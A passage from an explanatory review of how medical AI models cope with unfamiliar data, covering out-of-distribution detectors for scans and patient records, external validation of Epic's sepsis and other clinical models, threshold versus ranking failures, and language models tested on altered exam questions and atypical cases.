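The winning method's lead is less impressive than it looks. The method combines distances from every layer of the network, and early layers respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, which change with the scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this probably explains its success. It was nearly perfect on cells that differed from the training data in species, scanner and laboratory, but much worse on a different cell type from the same scanner and institution, which is the kind of change a new disease at the same hospital would bring.

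All the figures may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned the detectors' settings on other images from the near datasets, which a hospital can rarely do.

On everyday photographs, however, scores based on probabilities or logits do better than scores based on features alone, so a developer who picks the winner of a general benchmark may pick a poor detector for medicine. ViM came closest to working on both, with an average AUROC of 0.81 on the near medical images and 0.72 on the ImageNet benchmark. Gutbrod and colleagues leave the explanation for future research, but suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, so familiar ones form tighter clusters in feature space. In two of their datasets, the pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.15, compared with 0.23 for ImageNet.

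### Plainly unfamiliar inputs

The easiest task is recognising the wrong kind of image. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, compared a neural network with a set of decision trees at separating ordinary colour photographs of the retina from other images, including chest X-rays, brain scans and pictures of skin. The decision trees used 39 hand-designed measurements, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark. Both methods had an AUROC of 1.000, on more than 60,000 images in all.

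This is strong evidence that a simple filter can stop a misfiled X-ray, but weak evidence about harder cases. Both methods learned from labelled examples of the unfamiliar images, and two of the four external test collections, those of skin and bowel images, are also listed as training collections. Since 96% of the external images were not retinal photographs, a filter that rejected every image would have been 96% accurate.

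The paper recommends the decision trees because they took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 183 for the network. But loading the model and the image took 173 of those 183 milliseconds. A system that kept the model in memory would avoid most of that loading time, and the network might then be just as fast.

Distance-based scores also work well on plainly unfamiliar patient records. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) used two intensive-care databases, eICU with 54,826 patients and MIMIC-IV with 18,180. They trained networks on one database to predict deaths in hospital, then tested whether detectors could recognise patients from the other. With one type of network, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.97 for models trained on eICU and 1.00 for models trained on MIMIC-IV.

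Confidence scores could do much worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar patients. For a simple network trained on MIMIC-IV, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.13, so if one foreign and one familiar patient were paired at random, the network would be more confident about the foreign one about 87% of the time. Absurd values had the same effect, as Hein and colleagues' theorem would suggest. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one value in eICU records by 10, the AUROC was 0.41. When they multiplied the value by 1,000, the AUROC fell to 0.14, while the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.89. A transformer did better, with AUROCs for softmax confidence of 0.66 on foreign patients and 0.71 on values multiplied by 1,000.

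An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the score helps distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs but ranks them in the wrong order. A developer who knew this in advance could reverse the score, but whether it needs reversing depends on the unfamiliar inputs. For example, the same simple network's confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 when the unfamiliar patients came from other care units in the same database.

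Detectors can also miss images that are plainly unfamiliar. In OpenMIBOOD's surgical test, most of the scores in the table did worse on far inputs than on near ones. Some of the far images showed polyps inside the bowel, and the network often labelled these "no instrument" with high confidence. That label may well have been correct, which is another reason to separate unfamiliar inputs from errors.

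Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, have similar problems. They classify an image by comparing its features with those of short descriptions, such as "an X-ray image showing pneumonia", and choosing the closest match. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models' confidence reveals unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images were everyday photographs from ImageNet, a standard confidence score had an AUROC of 0.76 for a model specialised in eye images, 0.63 for a general medical model and 0.52 for a pathology model.

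When Ju and colleagues made the descriptions more detailed, the general medical model's AUROC for detecting everyday photographs fell as low as 0.13. Some models confidently put all of these photographs into a single class. A general model with little medical training could not classify the medical images, but it detected the photographs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Medical training had improved diagnosis but not the ability to recognise non-medical pictures.

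### Inputs close to the training data

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's lung study allows a direct comparison between near and far inputs. None of the unfamiliar scans came from a lung cancer dataset. The near scans showed the chests of patients who had blood clots in the lungs or had tested negative for COVID-19, and the far scans showed kidney cancer or a healthy abdomen. The network outlined something on almost 90% of all these scans. The table gives AUROCs.

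| Detector | Blood clots (near) | COVID-19 negative (near) | Kidney cancer (far) | Healthy abdomen (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.886 | 0.866 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.873 | 0.845 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| RF-Deep | 0.958 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| RF-Deep, no examples of the tested kind | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The Mahalanobis distance was better than softmax confidence on far scans and slightly worse on near ones. RF-Deep was best on both, but its random forest had the advantage of training on examples of each kind of unfamiliar scan. When the researchers withheld the kind they were testing from its training (last row), far scans remained easy to detect, but near ones became harder.

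The AUROCs for the near scans make RF-Deep look more reliable than it would be in a clinic. With the threshold set to accept 95% of lung cancer scans, it missed 15% of the scans with blood clots and 26% of the COVID-19-negative ones. When it was trained without examples of the kind being tested, it missed 26% and 43%, respectively. Since each kind of scan came from its own public collection, RF-Deep may have partly learned to recognise the collection, as Zech and colleagues' network recognised the hospital.

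Detection of near inputs can fail completely on patient records. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also trained models on intensive-care patients over 70 and treated younger patients from the same database as unfamiliar. No detector had an AUROC much above 0.5 on eICU, and the best reached 0.57 on MIMIC-IV. When the training patients came from a heart unit, detectors were better at recognising patients from outside it, with AUROCs of up to 0.80.

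Overlap between the age groups' records probably explains much of the failure with age. The records of a patient of 69 and a patient of 71 may be indistinguishable, so even an ideal detector would make many mistakes. Some of these mistakes would be harmless, because a model that works at 71 will often work at 69. The results for a single value multiplied by 10 are more worrying, because this is clearly an error. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on eICU and 0.78 on MIMIC-IV, and most confidence scores were at or below chance.

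Ju and colleagues found the same difficulty in vision-language models. For the eye model, the standard confidence score had an AUROC of 0.54 on eye diseases missing from its list of classes, and 0.42 on known conditions photographed with an ultra-wide-field camera. More detailed descriptions, written by a language model and checked by clinicians, raised these to 0.67 and 0.88. For the pathology model, they raised the AUROC for missing diseases from 0.56 to 0.63 but lowered it for known conditions in unfamiliar kinds of image from 0.40 to 0.38. Adapting the models with a few labelled examples of the known classes helped in most cases, but the best result for missing diseases was still only 0.78. One reviewer of the paper objected that the gains were inconsistent across models and types of shift, and the results support that objection.

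### How many alarms are correct

An alarm is less likely to be correct when unfamiliar inputs are rare, just as a positive test is less likely to be correct when a disease is rare. Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 scans through a detector, and 1% of them are unfamiliar. The detector catches 95% of unfamiliar scans and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

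| Share of scans that are unfamiliar | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

Tests often use about as many unfamiliar inputs as familiar ones, as in the first row; Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's did. The same detector would look excellent in such a test, but ten out of eleven of its alarms at the hospital would be false. For half of its alarms to be correct when 1% of scans are unfamiliar, it would have to flag fewer than 1% of familiar scans while catching 95% of unfamiliar ones. RF-Deep had a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 85% for blood clots. At those rates, about 15% of alarms would be correct if 1% of scans were unfamiliar.

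The absence of an alarm is more informative. Of the 8,915 scans that the detector passes, only 5 are unfamiliar, or about 1 in 1,800, compared with 1 in 100 before screening. This assumes that the detector catches 95% of every kind of unfamiliar scan. That assumption is fragile, because RF-Deep's detection rate dropped on kinds it had not been trained on.

Whether a hospital can tolerate so many false alarms depends on how much work it takes to check each one. A technician can see in seconds whether someone has sent an abdominal scan to a program built for lung scans. If the detector flags a chest scan that looks ordinary, a radiologist may have to read the whole scan and still not find out why it was flagged. Single alarms of this kind may be of little use, even where a sudden rise in their number would be a good sign that something has changed.

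## Clinical models moved to new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals the Epic Sepsis Model to predict it. The model computes a score for each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert. The first version, from 2018, is a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. The second, from 2022, combines many decision trees. Epic developed both on records from a few hospitals, and hundreds of others have used them, so the question, as with neural networks, is how well they work on unfamiliar patients.

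### The dispute over the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported an AUROC of 0.63 when they tested it on 27,697 of their own patients. With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of those in which the patient had sepsis. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health system, that only 12% of alerts were correct, so doctors would have to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

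Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and discarded scores computed after a clinician had intervened. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so a high score could partly reflect what a doctor already suspected. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset differently.

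A later experiment shows how much the definition of sepsis can matter. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the second version on records from Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in and around Boston. They then ran it on 198,494 later visits without showing the scores to staff, and compared the same scores with each of three standard definitions.

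| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

Keeping only the scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the restriction also changed the mix of patients, and this may explain some of the fall. Even so, for the same model at the same hospitals, changing the sepsis definition and cut-off time moved the AUROC by about as much as the gap between the Epic and Michigan figures.

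The definition cannot explain differences between hospitals that one team assessed in the same way. A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for the first version. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a summary from the University of Michigan's IHPI, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

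*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the results for each of the nine hospitals. At the two where 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56. At the other seven, where 4% to 8% had it, they ranged from 0.60 to 0.72. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is about −0.8 across all nine but only about −0.2 among those seven, so the evidence that AUROC falls as the sepsis rate rises comes largely from two hospitals.

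### Epic's other models and the new version

Patel and colleagues, at the New York hospital group Northwell Health, reviewed 22 studies of Epic's models, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares Epic's own AUROCs with the averages from outside tests.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Average elsewhere | Range of results elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
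| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death (end-of-life index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.67–0.83* |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

*95% confidence interval of the average; the three individual results were 0.71, 0.73 and 0.82.

None of the five averages exceeds 0.79. Two other models, each tested in one outside study, scored higher. One predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed (0.84), and the other predicts deaths in intensive care (0.89, compared with Epic's 0.90).

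The averages don't show how much the patients differed between studies. For the end-of-life index, 99% of the patients came from a single study of adults aged 65 or older, where the AUROC was 0.82. The other two studies included only cancer patients, who are more alike in their risk of dying and therefore harder to rank. The average gave these small studies almost as much weight as the large one. The readmission model's 0.51 came from 467 patients receiving antibiotics at home after leaving hospital. At a hospital in Switzerland, which has a different health system, the same model scored 0.69, not far below Epic's 0.73.

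Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. The reply is fair for sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The second version was better than the first at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

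All four health systems had first fine-tuned the new version on their own past patients, so the study cannot show how well it works without local training. The alerts may also have influenced the labels, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do so. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that this effect was small.

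The AUROCs also depend on the unit of evaluation. The range of 0.82 to 0.92 comes from counting each hospital stay as one case. When Wong and colleagues instead checked whether sepsis followed each score within four hours, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.86, and only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis in that time.

### Ranking failure and threshold failure

A model can fail at a new hospital because it no longer ranks ill patients above healthy ones, or because its threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose four healthy patients at hospital A score 10, 20, 30 and 40, and four ill patients score 60, 65, 70 and 75. A threshold of 50 separates the two groups. At hospital B, some difference in the data adds 25 points to every score. The healthy patients now score 35, 45, 55 and 65, so the model wrongly flags two of them. The AUROC is still 1, and raising the threshold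 to 75 would correct both errors. If the scores of ill and healthy patients had overlapped instead, no threshold could fully separate them.

Threshold failure has occurred in real data. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes neural networks trained at Ilsan Hospital in South Korea to predict a sudden loss of kidney function, then tested elsewhere with the same thresholds. A transformer that predicts 48 hours ahead ranked patients almost as well in MIMIC-IV, an American intensive-care database, as at Ilsan.

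| | Ilsan | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.907 | 0.900 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 99% |
| Specificity | 81% | 68% |
| Patients with kidney injury | 11.4% | 4.9% |
| Alarms that were correct | 37% | 14% |

Scores in MIMIC-IV were generally higher relative to the threshold, so the model caught more kidney injuries but also raised more false alarms. Kidney injury was also rarer there, which alone would have reduced the share of correct alarms from 37% to about 19% if sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same. The change in scores accounts for the rest of the fall.

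Results for chest X-rays are more mixed. Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, trained a network to detect pneumonia in children in Guangzhou, China, and tested it on X-rays from a collection assembled in Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.996 to 0.949. The network classified 41% of the normal X-rays as pneumonia.

A difference in prevalence cannot explain those false alarms. About three-quarters of the Guangzhou films showed pneumonia, and the reported figures imply that about half of the new ones did. But a change in prevalence alone does not affect specificity. The network's specificity in Guangzhou must have been at least 92%, even if every error there was a false alarm, and it was 59% on the new films. The normal films must have differed in some other way, such as the patients' ages or the equipment.

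The threshold failed on the new films, and the ranking also worsened more than the AUROC suggests. The network ranked a normal film above a pneumonia film in 0.4% of pairs from Guangzhou and in 5.1% of pairs from the new collection. If the scores within each group roughly follow a bell curve, the best threshold for the new films would give an accuracy of about 88%, recovering a little under half of the lost accuracy. Even this estimate may be too high, because public X-ray collections often reuse one another's images, and any overlap with the training data would inflate the results.

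A poorly set threshold can also cause a model to miss cases. *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (Hooker, Rossom and colleagues, 2026) covers 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems. The model ranked patients by risk well, with an AUROC of 0.815, but it underestimated the risk of those who went on to have an opioid disorder or overdose, and its sensitivity was very low. A lower threshold would catch more of these patients but cause more false alarms.

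Hospitals can need different thresholds even when each trains the model on its own data. In Wong and colleagues' study of the new sepsis model, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

Vaussenat and colleagues trained a network to diagnose skin cancer on images from Vienna and tested it on images from Barcelona, where accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%. The network detected only 45.2% of melanomas in Vienna and 18.6% in Barcelona. It chose the most probable of seven diagnoses, and 67% of the training images showed ordinary moles, so it needed strong evidence to choose melanoma. The researchers give no AUROC for Barcelona, so it is unclear whether the network still ranked melanomas above moles but gave them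 too little probability, or had stopped recognising them. A hospital could fix only the first problem by adjusting the network's output.

### Models that held up

In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke Health's Sepsis Watch model at four emergency departments in Summa Health, a community health system. Across 205,005 encounters in 2020 and 2021, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 by site. This is strong evidence that it could rank patients by sepsis risk at hospitals unlike the academic centre where it was developed.

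The comparison with the Epic model's 0.63 at Michigan is not entirely fair, because the Michigan patients had all been admitted to hospital. An emergency department also sees many people with minor problems, who are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Sepsis Watch still raised many false alarms. Its area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of correct alarms across thresholds, was 0.177 to 0.252. A review, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, rated the study's risk of bias as moderate.

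The kidney models still performed well at new hospitals when they used data up to the time of diagnosis (the 0-hour models), but failed when they had to predict the diagnosis three days ahead (the 72-hour models). Lee, Yoon and colleagues tested them on 68,615 admissions at Chuncheon Sacred Heart Hospital, also in South Korea, and on 5,623 admissions from MIMIC-IV. The table gives AUROCs for three neural networks and for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees.

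| Model | Ilsan | Chuncheon | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, 0 hours | 0.961 | 0.818 | 0.963 |
| Recurrent network, 0 hours | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.956 |
| Transformer, 0 hours | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 |
| XGBoost, 0 hours | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.686 |
| Convolutional network, 72 hours | 0.944 | 0.759 | 0.648 |
| Recurrent network, 72 hours | 0.928 | 0.631 | 0.599 |
| Transformer, 72 hours | 0.901 | 0.776 | 0.713 |
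| XGBoost, 72 hours | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.673 |

At 0 hours, all three networks did at least as well in American intensive care as at Ilsan, and the transformer did almost as well at Chuncheon. But the injury is already under way by then, so the task is closer to recognising it than predicting it. At 72 hours, when a warning would be most useful, every network's performance fell by more than 0.12 at both new sites.

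The paper concludes that deep learning generalised much better than the simpler methods. This is true of the 0-hour models in MIMIC-IV, but at Chuncheon, XGBoost slightly outperformed the convolutional network at 0 hours and beat all three networks at 72 hours.

The way the researchers selected patients also calls for caution. Patients with kidney injury needed at least 72 hours of earlier data to be included, while the others needed only 12 hours. The median stay in MIMIC-IV was 1.6 days. If a network could detect how long a patient had been in hospital, it could use this as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and the shortcut would work at all three sites.

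In *Disease classification via interpretable machine learning based on multi-center routine coagulation test*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found almost no loss in performance when they moved models based on blood-clotting tests to new hospitals. They trained on data from eight Chinese hospitals and tested on two others. At those two hospitals, the best model, again based on decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.949 for recognising heart valve disease and 0.830 for lung infection. In cross-validation, where test patients came from the same pool as the training patients, the figures were 0.950 and 0.802.

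All the hospitals used the same model of analyser, so the results do not show how well the method works with different equipment. The two test hospitals supplied only about a tenth of the data, or roughly 85 patients for valve disease, which leaves that result uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction. The most informative measurement for valve disease was the INR, which shows how slowly blood clots. Patients with valve disease often take anticoagulants, which raise the INR. The model may therefore be recognising treatment that follows a diagnosis, as with chest drains and collapsed lungs, in which case it would be of little help in finding undiagnosed patients.

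### How large the drop usually is

The best available estimate comes from *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of models for intensive care. On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower on external data (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.052). It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of the studies. For a model that starts at 0.85, an average drop would raise the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 15% to about 19%.

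This average covers only models that have been tested elsewhere, and most have not. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* reviewed 75 studies of patients with sepsis and found external validation in 27 and prospective evidence in three. Developers whose model fails at a second hospital have less reason to publish the result, which would make the typical drop look too small. Many of the studies also use the same few public databases, a reliance that Rockenschaub and colleagues warn about. A model that stays accurate when moved from one American intensive-care database to another may not do so elsewhere.

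Small cohorts make individual results unreliable. Suppose a model has a true AUROC of 0.80 and a hospital tests it on 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have the disease. The measured AUROC will vary by chance, usually falling between about 0.70 and 0.90. Such a study could therefore show a drop of 0.05 when performance hasn't changed, or miss a real decline.

Small development studies can also exaggerate the drop. If researchers publish the models with the highest AUROCs, some of those figures will be high by luck, and the luck won't carry over to new patients. The drop would then look like distribution shift, although the model was never as good as its first result suggested. Publication bias can therefore push the estimate in either direction, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

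The spread in performance between hospitals matters more to a buyer than the average, because a hospital can't tell from the average alone whether the model it buys will work well there. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* pooled 22 studies of models that predict sepsis more than four hours ahead and found an average AUROC of 0.926. But the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result should fall, ran from a poor 0.685 to an excellent 0.986.

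### Comparing the explanations

Differences in equipment are a plausible reason that image models lose accuracy at new hospitals, since a network can identify the hospital from the film alone. But models that use only patient records also lose accuracy, so equipment cannot be the whole explanation. In the chest X-ray study, the new films differed in both origin and equipment, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

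The evidence for an effect of patient mix is stronger. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of visits ended with the emergency department sending the patient home. With the same model, hospitals and definition, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Most of those sent home were easy to identify as free of sepsis, which raised the overall figure.

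The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study fit this explanation.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model did better in health systems where more of the sepsis began before admission. This may be because infections that patients arrive with are usually easier to recognise than those that develop during a complicated hospital stay. But there were only four health systems, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

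Alerts are usually less likely to be correct where a condition is rarer. AUROC was higher at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

Hospital workflow affects which data the model receives and when. The new sepsis model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore those scores. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within that hour, before a blood count was available, compared with 10% at Emory. Wong and colleagues excluded these patients when calculating the AUROC. So the model could have a good AUROC at a hospital with a slow laboratory and still give no usable warning for many patients with sepsis.

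A model can be useful even if it performs worse than its vendor reported. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a model that fell short of its vendor's figures in two children's emergency departments. The researchers attribute the shortfall to local workflows, record-keeping and patients. After the departments introduced the model's alerts, children with sepsis received their first intravenous fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. The study compared periods before and after the alerts, so other changes in care may have contributed. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

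A model can appear to lose more accuracy at a new hospital than it really does if its original accuracy was overestimated. The Vienna skin collection contains several photographs of many lesions. When Vaussenat and colleagues split it at random, photographs of the same lesion ended up in both the training and the test data. Keeping all photographs of a lesion in the same set lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 79.5%, so this overlap accounted for about 2 of the 16.5 points apparently lost between Vienna and Barcelona.

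A related problem is that the chest network's 97.9% accuracy may partly reflect a training schedule fitted to the Guangzhou films. The researchers adjusted the schedule after seeing the network fail on those films. With a scheduling rule applied equally to all their datasets, its average accuracy was 92.5%. A fresh test set from Guangzhou would have revealed this kind of overfitting, without any change of hospital.

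Another risk is that the model with the highest score at one hospital may be the least suited to use on a ward, even when the test there is sound. On held-out patients at Ilsan, the convolutional network had the highest AUROC of the three 0-hour kidney networks and the transformer had the lowest. At Chuncheon, the order was reversed. When Lee, Yoon and colleagues simulated continuous monitoring with a threshold of 0.5, the convolutional network raised an alarm for more than 98% of patients without kidney injury, compared with 7% to 8% for the transformer.

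## Language models given unfamiliar medical cases

A hospital can compare a child's X-ray with the films used to train its chest network if the vendor shares them, but it can't compare a case with a large language model's training data, which are mostly undisclosed. It is also unclear which data should count as the training distribution, since developers train the model first on text, then on example answers, and often on people's ratings of its answers. The text probably includes textbooks, case reports and patients' posts on internet forums, so even a very rare disease may be in-distribution. A routine note full of one hospital's abbreviations could differ more from the training data than a well-known case of a rare disease does.

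Researchers usually test unfamiliarity indirectly. They change a question's answer options, wording or context, or choose cases that differ from textbook examples, and see whether the model's accuracy falls. It can fall because the new questions are unlike the training data or because they are harder. Few studies give physicians the same questions, which would help to tell these explanations apart. If physicians' accuracy does not fall too, added difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

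### Removing the correct answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a public collection based on the US medical licensing exam. They replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 questions. Six models answered the original and altered versions of those 68.

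| Model | Correct, original (of 68) | Correct, modified (of 68) | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38 |

The tests took place in March and April 2025, and newer models have since replaced all six. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least, are reasoning models, meaning they work through a problem at length before answering.

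Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on the original and modified questions, so a lower score on the modified version suggests that it relies on familiar patterns. This argument is incomplete because the modified questions are also harder. Someone unsure of the original answer can pick the option that fits best, but this strategy always fails on the modified version. No physicians took the modified test, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen. The patients in the questions also stayed the same, so the test shows how models handle an awkward answer format but provides little evidence about how they handle unfamiliar patients.

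In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version with 17 models, including GPT-5.2. Some of their questions came from clinical challenges in the medical journal JAMA, which describe complicated real patients and ask what to do next. When the correct answer was missing and three wrong ones remained, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" in about 50% of these cases and GPT-4o in about 30%. Random guessing would give 25%, and several smaller models did worse. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average by only 2.4 percentage points.

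The wording of the option also mattered. GPT-5.2 chose it in 25% of cases when it read "I don't know" and in 20% when it read "I need assistance". The patients and the wrong answers were the same each time, so medical difficulty can't explain the fall from 50%. When both "None of the above" and "I don't know" were available, GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

However, some of the answers that Guo and colleagues count as wrong may be defensible. If the best next step is missing from a list, the second-best may still be reasonable. In the earlier study, the clinician confirmed only 68 of 100 modified questions, and Guo and colleagues describe no such check. They report that the gap between finding the correct answer and rejecting wrong ones grows with model size. Part of this growth occurs because a small model that guesses at random scores 25% on both tasks and so has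 no gap.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the JAMA cases are probably out of distribution, but they don't test this. The cases are published, so they may well be in the training data. Journals also pick such cases because they are difficult.

A more direct test of unfamiliarity uses facts newer than the model. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) used drugs approved in 2025, after the tested models' training data ended. The researchers inserted the drugs' names into passages of health information and told the models to refuse to answer if they didn't know the drug. In eight widely used languages, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused about 90% to 95% of the time, while three models specialised in medicine refused only 29% to 39% of the time.

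These results suggest that some models can decline to answer questions about unfamiliar material when instructed to. But the score counts only refusals, so a model that refused every question would get 100%. Some of the drugs may also have been less new to the models than they seem, because clinical trial reports can appear years before a drug is approved.

### Typical and atypical patients

Two studies from late 2026 give very different impressions of how well models handle real cases. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, took 400 outpatient and emergency cases from a Shanghai hospital and prepared six versions of each. One used standard medical prose. The other five sounded very polite, poorly educated, anxious, or unusually precise, or were in dialect. The facts stayed the same, but "retrosternal crushing pain" might become "a heavy pressure in the chest".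 Eight models diagnosed every version three times in Chinese and three times in English, making 115,200 calls in total.

The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy of the five strongest models across the six versions.

| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9–99.1% | 98.0–98.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5–98.2% | 98.4–99.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7–97.8% | 97.2–97.7% |
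| Qwen4-Max | 93.0–95.8% | 93.9–95.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.3–94.0% | 92.2–94.3% |

This is good evidence that a patient's way of writing hardly affects a current model's diagnosis when the case is straightforward. Xia limits the conclusion to common conditions, typical symptoms and complete information. The high scores show how much the first two limits matter. The models received a history of about 100 Chinese characters and the department the patient had visited, which narrows the choice, but no examination findings or test results. The best named the recorded diagnosis about 98% of the time. With cases this easy, a model could get the answer right even if the wording somewhat confused it.

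A Chinese answer counted as correct if its text matched the recorded diagnosis. An English answer needed only 60% of the words to overlap, so "type 1 diabetes mellitus" could count as a match for "type 2 diabetes mellitus". Such errors affect the absolute accuracy more than the comparison between the six versions, because the same scoring applied to all of them.

The changed wording may already have been familiar to the models. Internet forums are full of anxious, informal descriptions of symptoms, and a language model's training data probably includes many of them.

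In the other study (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026, *ClinEdge*), seven consumer AI systems did very badly on 32 real cases. Most involved bones and joints, and all but one came with an X-ray, scan or photograph. The researchers chose each case because it had a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to the patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades.

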